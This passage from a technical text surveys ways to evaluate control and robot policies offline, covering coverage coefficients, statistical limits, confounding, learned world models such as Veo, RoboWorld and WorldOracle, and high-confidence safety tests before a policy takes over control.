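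Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the learned value of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average 0, but the error of the highest-rated action averages 1.5. With 100 actions, it averages 2.5.

Training can then make the problem much worse. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, explain this with the usual training target for a logged step:

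target = r + γ × max over a' of Q(s', a')

The maximum covers every possible action in the next state, so an overestimate there raises the target for the previous state. If this adds 1.5 to every target and γ is 0.99, the total overestimate can reach about 150.

A policy that can act during training eventually tries an action whose value Q overestimates, and the poor result corrects Q. A policy trained offline can't try the action, so the overestimate is never corrected this way. According to Durkin and colleagues, the standard techniques for stabilizing training reduce the overestimates only slightly.

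Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) computes its training targets with the candidate policy's own next action rather than the maximum over actions. But if the candidate came from maximizing a value function trained on the same log, it tends to choose actions whose value that function overestimated. FQE's value function is trained on that log too and may overestimate the same actions, so the evaluation is less independent than it looks.

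*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested learning methods on Atari games with data from a single policy. The existing methods performed worse than the policy that had produced the data. The methods that performed best also had stable value estimates.

One remedy is to keep the policy close to the logged actions. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), a separate network learns which actions are likely in each state of the log, and the policy chooses among those. Implicit Q-learning, which Durkin and colleagues tested on a simulated polymer reactor, never needs the value of an unlogged action because its target uses an estimate close to the value of the best logged actions in similar states. The reactor logs came from controllers with randomized tunings, so they varied more than logs from one fixed controller would. Even so,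 the offline policies had steady offsets from the setpoint.

### Measuring coverage

A *coverage coefficient* measures how far the candidate's behavior departs from the log. The simplest version is a largest ratio:

C = max over (s, a) of [ share of the candidate's time in (s, a) / share of the log in (s, a) ]

Suppose three state-action pairs make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the log, and the candidate would spend 50%, 40% and 10% of its time in them. Dividing the candidate's share by the log's share gives ratios of 0.56, 4.4 and 10, so C, the largest, is 10. A less strict version of C averages the ratios over the candidate's time and is about 3.1. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives an error bound whose main part shrinks like √(C/n), where C is the averaged version and n is the number of logged steps. The log therefore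 needs about three times as many steps as data from the candidate itself to make that part equally small. If the candidate reaches a pair that the log lacks, both versions of C are infinite.

With continuous actions, both versions are infinite for any deterministic candidate, even if the logged actions vary randomly. The candidate outputs one exact number in a given state, and the probability that a random logged action equals that number is zero. Haußmann and colleagues therefore count logged actions within a small window around the candidate's action. If the logged actions spread evenly over a range of width 2 and the window has width 0.2, the ratio is 10. The chiller controller has 12 settings, and if they all varied this way independently, the ratio would be 10^12. A wider window lowers the ratio but treats actions with different effects as the same.

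When a method learns a policy by repeated regression, the data it needs grows steeply with the number of continuous action variables. By one calculation, which uses a common smoothness assumption, halving the loss takes about 8 times as much data with one such variable and about 16,000 times as much with 12. No method can improve on that rate for all problems of this kind.

### What the impossibility result assumes

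Good coverage may still not be enough over a long horizon. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove this under favorable assumptions in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* They assume that each state-action pair has d known features, that the true Q of every policy is a weighted sum of them, and that the log covers every direction in feature space as evenly as possible. In a one-step task, ordinary regression would estimate the weights well from a moderate amount of data, but over H steps any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a fixed error.

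Their proof constructs a plant with m = d/2 ordinary states at each step and one special state. The log shows the plant entering the special state but never what happens next. The argument is as follows:

1. The features of the special state are the sum of m ordinary feature vectors, divided by √m. If each of those m ordinary pairs is worth v, the special state must be worth m × v/√m, or √m × v.
2. One action leads from every ordinary state to the next special state, so the value of that action equals the value of the next special state.
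3. Going backward from the end, the value therefore grows by a factor of √m at each step, or m^(H/2) in total.
4. The only informative rewards in the log come at the last step. They are +1 or −1, almost like a fair coin toss.

With d = 20 and H = 10, the total factor is 100,000. A policy that starts in the special state has a value of 0 if the final rewards average 0, and a value of 1 if they average 0.00001. Telling these two cases apart takes around ten billion samples.

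Wang and colleagues give two conditions under which evaluation is feasible. The first is that the features the candidate would meet at each next step stay close to those in the log. This condition is strict because their error bound multiplies one shift factor per step. Over the 288 steps of a chiller's day, a factor of 1.01 per step compounds to about 18, and a factor of 1.1 to almost a trillion. The second condition, completeness, is that a weighted sum of features can represent the targets exactly in every round of FQE.

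Amortila and colleagues describe a single coefficient that covers both cases. They assume only that the candidate's own Q is a weighted sum of the features. To calculate the coefficient, they use the log to fit a linear model that predicts the next features under the candidate from the current ones. They then run this model forward from the starting state and compare the discounted average of the features it predicts with the features in the log.

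If there is one feature, with a typical size of 1 both in the log and at the start, and the linear model multiplies it by g at each step, the coefficient is

C = ( (1 − γ) / (1 − γ g) )²

With γ = 0.9, C is 1 for g = 1, 3.3 for g = 1.05 and 100 for g = 1.1, and it grows without bound as g approaches 1.11. The linear model's features can grow even when the plant's real features stay bounded. This happens in Wang and colleagues' example, where the linear model multiplies the special state's features by √m at every step.

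An engineer can estimate this coefficient from the log, and it correctly indicates a problem for the one-line plant. With a quadratic cost, Q depends on x², x u and u². If u is always −0.35 x, all three are multiples of x², so no amount of data can separate their weights and the coefficient is treated as infinite.

These results concern guarantees, so a large coefficient doesn't prove that an estimate is wrong. A small coefficient is reassuring only if Q is a weighted sum of the chosen features, which may be impossible to confirm from the log. RoboFQE gave fairly accurate estimates for policies close to its data, so long horizons don't always make evaluation fail in practice.

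### Simpler checks and how they fail

Teams often use quicker checks, all of which can pass a dangerous policy. The easiest check is to count how many of the candidate's actions fall outside the logged range. Suppose the largest deviation in the one-line log is 6, so the logged actions run from −2.1 to 2.1. On the logged states, the unstable candidate B never leaves this range, because its actions are smaller than the old controller's. The safe candidate A leaves it in about 4% of steps. The check does not include the state, so it cannot detect that B applies −0.6 at x = 4, while the old controller applied −0.6 only at x = 1.7.

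A nearest-neighbor check measures the distance from the candidate's state and action to the closest pair in the log. A and B are equally far outside the data, so the check can't show which one is dangerous. It also becomes less sensitive when there are many variables. If 50 readings and 12 settings were independent and each had a standard deviation of 1, two typical rows of the log would be about 11 apart. Changing one setting by a full standard deviation would alter that distance by less than 1%. Density models, which estimate how common each pair is in the log, have the same weakness. Comparing the action only with actions from similar states helps if the engineer knows which readings should count as similar.

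Ensemble disagreement, the spread among models trained on the same log, is useful if the models extrapolate differently where data are missing, but they may all extrapolate the same way. Many regression programs add a small penalty on large coefficients. On the one-line log, this penalty selects the smallest pair that fits, about a = 0.76 and b = −0.27. Every model in the ensemble learns nearly the same pair, even if each trains on a different sample of the log. They all predict that the action works slightly backward, with a factor of 0.80 for B and 0.90 for A. The true factors are 1.05 for B and 0.65 for A.

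For logs with random actions, engineers can calculate the effective sample size from the importance weights w:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The effective sample size equals the number of logged decisions if all the weights are equal, and it falls when a few weights dominate. It can stay high even when actions the candidate would take are absent from the log. Suppose the old controller runs two chillers once in 10,000 decisions, the candidate does so half the time, and the log contains 1,000 decisions. The log probably never shows two chillers running. Every weight is then about 0.5, and the effective sample size is 1,000. The average weight should be close to 1 but is about 0.5, so checking it would reveal the problem in this case.

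### Pessimistic estimates

A pessimistic estimate subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, so a policy scores well only if the data support it. Suppose the log covers one good policy well enough to put a lower bound of 75% on its success rate. If a team chooses the policy with the highest lower bound, that policy must also succeed at least 75% of the time, as long as the bounds are valid. Pessimistic methods therefore need good coverage of only one good policy, as Haußmann and colleagues note, while the classical analyses of fitted Q-iteration require coverage of every policy.

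van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, construct a lower bound by counting the candidate's rewards only until it first reaches a state-action pair that the log doesn't cover. Everything after that counts as zero. This works only if rewards are never negative. A team that scores energy use as a negative reward has to add a constant first, because otherwise stopping early would make a policy look better.

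The method also gives the share of the candidate's discounted time that comes before the first uncovered pair, which can be small. If a candidate has a 5% chance of taking an uncovered action at each step and γ is 0.99, only 16% of its discounted time counts, so even an excellent policy would get a low score.

Critics object that pessimism blocks good policies merely because they are new, and they are right about the one-line log. If b could be anywhere from −1 to 2, the worst-case factor is 1.05 for A and 1.25 for B, so a pessimistic rule always keeps the old controller.

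Knowledge from outside the log can help where the log lacks data. If an engineer knows that the action pushes in the intended direction and that b is below 9, candidate A is stable in every model that still fits. Candidate B is stable only if b is below 0.75, so establishing its stability would take a test signal or better physical knowledge. When a policy gets a low pessimistic score, the team should check whether the cause is a large allowance for uncertainty, which is a reason to collect more data, or a poor central estimate, which is evidence against the policy itself.

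Pessimism also depends on an allowance for error that reflects how wrong the model could be. The ensemble's members agreed on the wrong sign of b, so a penalty based on their disagreement would have subtracted almost nothing from B's score.

### Causes that nobody logged

A log can do very well on coverage checks and still be misleading, because operators react to things it doesn't record. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, logged data can be interpreted causally only if, given the recorded history, the choice of action is unrelated to unrecorded influences on the outcome.

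Suppose a building hosts a large event on half the days, and the operator knows about these events but the log does not record them. The table gives the energy use in kWh.

| Type of day | How often the operator runs two chillers | Energy with one chiller | Energy with two chillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 100 | 90 |
| Event | 90% | 150 | 130 |

Running two chillers uses less energy than running one, both on event days and on other days. But most logged days with two chillers are event days, so their average is 126 kWh, compared with 105 kWh for days with one. Judged by these averages, a policy that always ran one chiller would appear to save 21 kWh, when it would actually use 15 kWh more.

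The operator chose each option on half the days, so the coverage coefficient for either policy is only 2. More data would make the wrong estimate more precise but would not correct it. The team could start recording events or randomize some of the choices. A random test signal works here, as it does on the one-line plant, because it is unrelated to what the operator knows.

The risk of confounding is high in plants where operators sometimes override a deterministic automatic controller. The overrides may be the only variation in the log from which to learn the effects of actions, but operators probably knew something that the sensors didn't measure when they intervened.

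### Plants that change after the log ends

Even a complete log describes the plant only as it was when the log was recorded. Suppose a valve wears after the log ends, and b falls from 1 to 0.7. A candidate with a gain of 0.25 would multiply deviations by 0.95 on the logged plant but by 1.025 on the worn one, so they would now grow. An evaluation that was exactly right about the old plant would still approve this candidate. The coverage checks would also give the same results as before the wear, because they compare the candidate with the old log.

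The old controller still keeps the worn plant stable, but its factor rises from 0.85 to 0.955. At one step every five minutes, three or four days of new data are enough to detect a change of that size. Engineers should compare recent data with the rest of the log before they trust an offline estimate. The comparison shows a change but not whether it was in a or b, because data from the old controller identify only their combination. Engineers also need to repeat the comparison until the trial begins, since a valve can wear while a candidate waits for approval.

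## Running the policy inside a learned model

A team that can't yet run a candidate policy on the plant can run it in a model of the plant learned from the logs. The policy then acts in closed loop with the model, so the result depends on how accurate the model is for the states and actions that the policy produces.

### From logs to imagined episodes

A *learned dynamics model* predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. If it generates video, researchers call it a *world model*. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, describe the procedure for robots that act on camera images:

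1. train the model on logged images and actions;
2. take a starting image from a log;
3. let the policy choose an action, or a short chunk of actions;
4. let the model generate the images that would follow, show them to the policy, and repeat from step 3 until the episode ends;
5. score the imagined episode, for example by asking a vision-language model whether the robot completed the task;
6. average the scores over many starting images and repeated runs.

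For the one-line plant, the model consists of the two constants a and b and the size of the noise. If the constants are right, episodes simulated in the model show candidate B's deviations growing.

One learned model can evaluate many candidate policies, whereas fitted Q evaluation (FQE) must train a new value function for each. Quevedo and colleagues argue that a model can also learn from many tasks and robots at once, because the same physical laws govern all of them. Engineers can watch the episodes the model generates to see how a policy fails, as well as how often. In tests by Fu and colleagues, running policies in a learned model ranked them better than FQE did when the logs were broad.

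Pretraining on other machines can help even when the model predicts sensor readings instead of images. In *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million episodes from 80 simulated environments, then adapted it to three simulated robots it had not seen. Pretraining reduced its prediction errors, including on logs from policies unlike those in the adaptation data, and improved its evaluation of policies. In a separate test, the model predicted the motion of pendulums under gravity values absent from its training data. Its squared error was about one-sixth as large when it received recent history as well as the current state. Recent history could also help on a plant that changes after the log ends, since recent readings contain information about the change.

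### One-step error and rollout error

The usual test of a dynamics model measures its *one-step error*. The model receives a logged state and action, and an engineer compares its prediction with the next logged state. In an imagined episode, the model receives its own previous prediction instead of a logged state, so its errors carry over from step to step.

Suppose the model's one-step prediction is off by at most e at every state on the true path. Suppose also that if two states differ by some amount, the model's predictions for them differ by at most L times that amount. If E(t) is the gap between the imagined and the true state after t steps, then

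E(t+1) ≤ L E(t) + e

The first term is the old gap after one more step, and the second is the new mistake. Starting from no gap, after H steps

E(H) ≤ e (1 + L + L² + ... + L^(H−1)) = e (L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is 1, the sum is simply e × H. The table shows the bound for e = 0.01.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.05 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

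After five steps, the three cases are hard to tell apart. After 50, the bound for L = 1.1 is more than 100 times the bound for L = 0.9, even though the one-step error is the same.

L depends on the policy as well as the plant, because the policy reacts to the predicted state. For example, suppose a model of the one-line plant has the right constants but adds 0.01 to every prediction. With candidate A in control, L is 0.65 and the gap never exceeds 0.03. With candidate B, L is 1.05 and the gap reaches 2.1 after 50 steps. If the model replays a fixed list of recorded actions, nothing corrects the deviation, so L is 1.2 and the gap reaches 455 after 50 steps. To judge how far to trust an imagined episode, an engineer should therefore measure the error over whole episodes, with feedback similar to the candidate's.

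In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) measured how prediction errors grow on simulated and real systems. They varied the system, the data and the model, and found that the system's own dynamics affected the size and shape of the error most. A better network may therefore reduce the error only slightly when the plant is unstable.

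The bound also assumes that e stays the same along the path. But e usually grows when the policy leaves the logged states, and the increase can't be measured from the log.

### The simulation lemma

Engineers care about the error in the return more than the error in the state. The *simulation lemma* gives a bound on it. Authors state the lemma under different conventions. In this version, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model has the correct reward function. The model's error is the *total variation distance* between its distribution for the next state and the plant's, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Let ε be the most this distance averages at any step, over the states and actions that the candidate would meet on the real plant. Then

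|expected return in the model − expected return on the plant| ≤ ε H (H − 1)/2

The bound follows from a thought experiment in which the model and the plant run side by side with shared randomness, so that they agree whenever possible. At each step, they separate with probability at most ε. If they separate after step t, at most H − 1 − t later rewards can differ. Summing ε × (H − 1 − t) over all steps gives the bound. For an endless episode with discount factor γ, the same argument gives γε/(1 − γ)². Some papers define the distance as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice as large, so their formulas contain an extra factor of one half.

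For a day of chiller control, with 288 steps and ε = 0.001, the return in the model could be wrong by up to 41 out of 288. The error bound grows quadratically with the number of steps, like the bound for imitation errors. The same caution applies, because ε refers to the states the candidate reaches, not the states in the log.

The lemma is often very loose for continuous states. On the one-line plant, a prediction that is off by 0.01 gives an ε of about 0.004, because the noise is much larger than the error. The bound over 50 steps is 4.9 out of 50, although candidate A's imagined path would barely differ from its true one. If the plant has no noise, any prediction error makes ε equal to 1 and the lemma gives no useful limit.

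### Better predictions, worse judgments

A model with a lower prediction error can be worse at judging policies. For example, one model of the one-line plant might have the right constants but add 0.2 to every prediction, which raises its mean squared error on the log by 0.04. A second model, from the previous section, multiplies x by 0.85 at each step whatever the action. It fits the log perfectly, so it has the lower error on held-out data. But it predicts that candidate B's deviations shrink, while the first model correctly predicts that they grow by 5% per step.

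Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) call this problem "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They found that models which predicted the next state better did not always lead to better control. Luo and colleagues accepted a higher prediction error in their chiller model in return for better responses to the actions.

Video models have a similar problem, because most of the pixels show background, such as a table or a wall. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compares world models on pairs of real and generated episodes, and reports that image realism alone does not determine which models evaluate policies best.

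### When the policy exploits the model

Developers also train policies inside learned models, and this undermines a later evaluation in the same model. Suppose that, because a pump was never off in the logs, a chiller model wrongly predicts that switching it off saves 5% of the energy and has no other effect. A policy trained in this model will learn to switch off the pump. Researchers call this use of a model's errors *model exploitation*. If the team then evaluates the policy in the same model, they will find a 5% saving. Adding new starting states or more simulated episodes will only make the wrong figure more precise.

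The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) raises a similar concern that a video model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the model. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains a robot policy with reinforcement learning inside a world model called WorldGym, then tests it there and on real arms. Only the test on real arms is independent of the model used to train the policy.

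A team that can't run such a test can evaluate the policy in a second model, trained on different data. If one model overestimates how well an action works because of a few unlucky samples, the other probably won't. But two halves of the same log have the same gaps, such as having no data with the pump switched off. An ensemble has the same limitation, since its members may all make the same wrong prediction. A second model helps more if it is built from another plant's data or from physics.

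Short rollouts give the model's errors less time to grow. The team starts from many logged states, runs the model for perhaps five steps, and uses a learned value function to estimate the rest, so the result also includes that function's errors. Short rollouts can also hide the failure the team is looking for. For example, Candidate B's deviation grows by only 28% in five steps.

Another remedy stops an imagined episode when the model's uncertainty gets too high and counts the remaining steps as failures. This removes the reward for reaching states poorly covered by the model's training data, as long as the uncertainty measure detects them. It can also leave few complete episodes. If each step has a 2% chance of triggering a stop, only about 36% of 50-step episodes reach the end.

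Finally, developers can train the video model on frames it generated, so that it learns to handle its own errors. This matches how the model is used, whereas ordinary training gives it only real past frames. However, the log contains the action that the demonstrator took from the real gripper position. If the generated gripper is 2 cm to the left, the next recorded frame does not show what that action would have done from there. A model trained on such pairs may learn to return to the recorded path regardless of the action.

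*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called Step Forcing. It adds noise to real frames, has the model remove part of the noise in a single step, and uses the slightly imperfect results as the past frames. In some training steps it skips the model's denoising and uses the noisy real frames directly, which keeps the actions matched to their real consequences.

In a small test with a robot pushing objects, models trained on 15-frame clips generated longer videos. The training methods differed little within the trained length. Beyond it, Step Forcing had a perceptual error of 0.077, compared with 0.106 for training on real frames and 0.108 for training on fully generated ones.

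### Robot policies in generated video

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether policies that succeed in generated video also succeed on real robots.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot. The model receives the current view from four cameras and the robot's planned poses, and generates the four views that follow. The researchers ran eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The researchers compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials.

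The model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates were too low but rose roughly in line with the real ones. The researchers also edited the starting images to add a new background, a distracting toy or an unfamiliar object, then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For their best policy, the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would lower success the most and distracting toys the least. The Pearson correlation between predicted and real success across these conditions was 0.86. The researchers tested five policies in these conditions, and the ranking was hardest to predict with unfamiliar objects, where all five did badly.

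The researchers then used the model to search for dangerous behavior. In the model, when the policy was instructed to grab a red block quickly, the gripper touched a person's hand. When instructed to close a laptop, the policy closed it without removing a pair of scissors lying on it. The researchers repeated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. Finding failures may be the most useful role for a world model before a first trial, because a team can confirm a predicted failure easily and safely. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, since the model may have wrongly predicted a harmless outcome.

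Quevedo, Liang and Yang trained a smaller model on robot data from many laboratories and had GPT-4o judge the episodes. In tests on simulated tasks, the model ranked policies correctly, but it underestimated a policy whose own episodes were in the model's training data and overestimated policies that acted differently. This bias is a problem for a gate with a fixed threshold, because the policies furthest from the data get the most inflated scores.

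*WorldGym*, the later version of this work by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, starts the model from images of real robot scenes and runs the policies OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X inside it. The paper reports that success in the model correlates highly with success on the real robots. Papernotes' summary of the paper gives the Pearson correlation as 0.78.

A correlation over only three policies would mean very little. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which repeats the WorldGym test with five world models, therefore compares success rates on 17 tasks, both for each policy and over all 51 pairs of policy and task. The pooled correlation can be high just because the model predicts which tasks are harder, even if it ranks the policies wrongly. Suppose policy A's real success rates are 90% on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, and policy B's are 80% and 10%. If a model swaps the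 two policies' results, it ranks them wrongly on both tasks, but the correlation over the four pairs is 0.96.

### The near-perfect correlation of RoboWorld

Jeon and colleagues obtained the strongest result. They compared their world model with *RoboArena*, a ranking that several laboratories produce by testing policies on real arms. Starting from the first images of RoboArena episodes, they ran eight policies in the model for 30 seconds at a time. The 4,186 episodes took 100 hours on a data-center GPU. The policies' average scores in the model had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with their RoboArena scores and a rank correlation of 0.970.

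The judge, GPT-4o, scored each episode from 0 to 5 rather than as a success or failure, so a policy still got credit for picking up an object that later vanished from the video. With success or failure alone, the rank correlation was 0.922. The difference between the two scoring methods is smaller than it looks, because with eight policies, swapping one pair of neighbors in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.976, and swapping three separate pairs lowers it to 0.929.

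With so few policies, a rough 95% interval for the rank correlation runs from 0.84 to 0.99. The thousands of episodes make each policy's score more precise but don't add any policies. The policies may also be closely related. According to *RoboArena* (2025), its first seven policies all came from two base models, PaliGemma and π0. The result is good evidence that the learned model can rank policies of this family on short tasks, but weaker evidence about a policy with a new design or one trained inside a world model.

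Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine and a nuclear facility. The scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena ranking, and Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could test policies for such places. But no real robot ran in these places, and the RoboArena ranking comes from ordinary rooms, so a model that ignored everything special about a mine would produce the same agreement.

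### WorldOracle and the missed grasp

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) test world models more directly in *WorldOracle*. They recorded 335 real episodes of human hands and two kinds of robot picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening or closing drawers. They give a model the first image and all the recorded actions, then compare the video it generates with what really happened. Most episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts. In the episodes recorded by people, about 40% of the attempts fail.

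In one example, the real gripper closes beside a piece of fruit and comes up empty, but in the generated video it lifts the fruit. In another, the generated arm closely follows the real arm's path, but a drawer that the real robot closed stays open.

The table shows two of the scores for one of the robots, on a scale from 0 to 100. The outcome score measures how often the video shows the same result as the real attempt, and the position score measures whether the arm and objects stay in the right places.

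| Model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, full episode | Position, first 30 s | Position, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

Every model got worse over the full episode. About 60% of attempts succeed, so a model that showed every attempt as a success would be right about 60% of the time, which makes even the best outcome score less impressive. The models' ranking also depends on the length of the test. By overall score, Cosmos 3 was second best for the first minute, but IRASim overtook it after 70 seconds. Results from eight-second or 30-second episodes, like those in the Veo and RoboWorld studies, are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would simulate a two-minute task. Deng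 and colleagues also found that video models had much larger errors on the longest simulated tasks, which they attribute to compounding errors.

The models predicted the arm's position much more accurately than the objects' positions. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 had a position score of 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the objects, and the same gap appeared for every model and robot. The action list almost completely determines where the arm goes, but how the objects move depends on contact, where a difference of a few millimeters may change the result.

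GE-Sim 2.0 had an advantage on this robot because its base model had trained on data from an earlier robot by the same maker. Its lead over the next-best model was 19.9 points on this robot and 6.8 on the other. The developers had adapted the models to the other robot with public data that looked quite different from the test scenes, so the scores on that robot may be closer to what a team would get with an off-the-shelf model.

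### Training on failures

A model trained on logs of human demonstrations can show a success where the gripper would miss, partly because the logs contain few misses. Suppose the fruit comes up in 98% of the recorded moments when a gripper closes near it. A model that always shows the fruit coming up is wrong in only 2% of those moments. To do better, it would have to learn from a few misses how the gripper's exact position separates a hit from a miss. A weak policy misses often, and the model shows many of those misses as successes.

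Duan and colleagues therefore included failures in their training data. They recorded 1,779 episodes of about a minute each, in which roughly 20% of the attempts were failed or clumsy. This gives a model examples of the same kind of movement ending in different ways. They did not train the models on the successes alone for comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The scores in the table come from models trained on this data, so including failures clearly did not solve the problem.

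The design of the models may also be a cause. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* argues that current models learn the effects of actions poorly, even when the data include many failures, because they treat actions as background information. It proposes a model that processes actions the same way it processes images and text.

The kind of failure in the training data matters too. A model trained on 10 cm gripper misses may still mispredict a 5 mm miss. The most useful failures would come from the candidate policy, but collecting them requires the closed-loop trial the team is deciding whether to run. Failures of earlier versions of the policy are the best available substitute.

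### How an unreliable model can still rank policies

The results from RoboWorld and WorldOracle seem to conflict, but a model can get many single episodes wrong and still rank policies well. Suppose a policy really succeeds with probability p, and the model turns a share f of failures into successes and a share g of successes into failures. The predicted success rate is

p (1 − g) + (1 − p) f = f + p (1 − f − g)

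If f and g are the same for all policies and add up to less than 1, the predicted success rate is a rising straight line in p, so it correlates perfectly with the real success rate. With f = 0.4 and g = 0.1, policies that actually succeed 20%, 60% and 80% of the time get predicted rates of 50%, 70% and 80%. The ranking is right, but a gate that requires a predicted rate of at least 50% would pass a policy that fails four times out of five.

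The ranking becomes unreliable if the policies fail in different ways. Suppose a fourth policy succeeds 40% of the time and nearly all its failures are narrow misses, so the model predicts success for 80% of them. Its predicted success rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 84%, which ranks it first. This kind of error is most likely when a team compares policies of different designs, or when one of them was trained in a model that counts near misses as successes.

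WorldOracle can't show how often this happens, because it replays recorded actions and no policy reacts to the generated images. It tests how accurate the model is, not how well it ranks policies. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) examined 160 benchmarks and found only four that turn a model's predictions into executed actions.

### Simulators rebuilt from real scenes

Another approach learns what the scene looks like but leaves the motion to a physics simulator. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues) builds a simulated copy of a room from a few minutes of video. The video provides the room's shapes and appearance, and a separate generative model builds the movable objects from photographs. A standard physics simulator then calculates contact and motion. Setting up a new scene takes less than 20 minutes of a person's work. Unlike SIMPLER, which places simulated objects in front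 of a fixed background image, *PolaRiS* can also produce the view from a camera on the robot's moving wrist.

Jain and colleagues compared more than 93,000 simulated attempts with 600 real ones and found an average Pearson correlation of 0.83. The correlation with the RoboArena scores was 0.98. They report that the open video models available to them handled physical contact poorly and so gave worse estimates of performance.

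A physics simulator also makes errors, though it won't make a fruit jump into an empty gripper. PolaRiS uses default settings for contact and usually estimates an object's weight from its size and a standard density. A full bottle and an empty one would then weigh the same, so a policy that would drop the full one in reality might pass in simulation. Cloth and liquids are also hard to simulate, while a video model can at least learn their appearance from recordings.

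PolaRiS gets its best correlations by also training each policy briefly on simulated demonstrations, which adapts it to the rendered images. The simulated score therefore measures the retrained policy, while the robot runs the original. That may be acceptable for ranking policies, but not for deciding whether a policy is ready to run on the robot.

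## From a score to a decision to hand over control

An offline score is only an estimate, so a team that hands over control because of it risks relying on an estimate that is too high. The team can allow for this by approving a candidate policy only if a deliberately low estimate of its performance, computed from the same data, still beats the current controller.

### A lower bound instead of an estimate

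A *lower confidence bound* is a number that lies below the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one. For n independent episodes with results between 0 and b, and an accepted error probability δ,

lower bound = average − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With 100 episodes, returns between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.12. If the current controller averages 0.60, a candidate must average at least 0.72 to pass.

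This assumes the candidate itself ran the 100 episodes. In an offline evaluation the old controller ran them, so each return is multiplied by an importance weight. If the weights can reach 10, b is 10 and the margin is 1.2. Even a perfect candidate, with a true return of 1, would typically get a lower bound of about −0.2, so in practice no candidate can pass. It takes 10,000 episodes to bring the margin back to 0.12. A limit of 10 is also optimistic for long episodes. If the ratio at each step can reach 1.25, the weight can reach 9 after 10 steps and 70,000 after 50.

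Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived a bound that copes better with a few enormous weights. They replace every weighted return X with Y = min(X, c), where c is a cap. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound for the capped average is also valid for the real one. If s² is the sample variance of Y,

lower bound = average of Y − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2 s² ln(2/δ) / n )

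A low cap c removes part of the average, while a high one makes the second term of the bound large. The method uses a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound.

"High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation" tests a new lower bound on the mean return using 100,000 episodes of mountain car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest in the data was about 316, although the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, and the new method gave 0.154.

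The new bound still needs a lot of data. With 100 episodes and a cap of 10, its second term alone is 0.87. In a simulator of online advertising, it took two million episodes to show with 95% confidence that a new policy with a true return of 0.086 was better than the old one, which had a return of 0.0765. The website behind the simulator had several hundred thousand visitors a day, whereas a chiller plant that produces one episode a day would need about 5,500 years to produce two million.

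### The safety test

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned such bounds into a complete gate:

1. put a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set;
2. use only the training set to find one candidate that should perform well and should also pass the test;
3. compute the candidate's lower bound on the test set;
4. return the candidate if the bound reaches the required performance, and otherwise return "no solution found".

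This procedure returns a policy that performs below the required level with probability at most δ. If it finds no solution, the old controller keeps running the system.

The candidate usually has to match the current controller, whose performance the team also estimates from a limited log. With 100 episodes for each controller and the 5% error probability split between them, each estimate has a margin of 0.14. The candidate's average must be 0.27 higher than the current controller's, even without importance weights.

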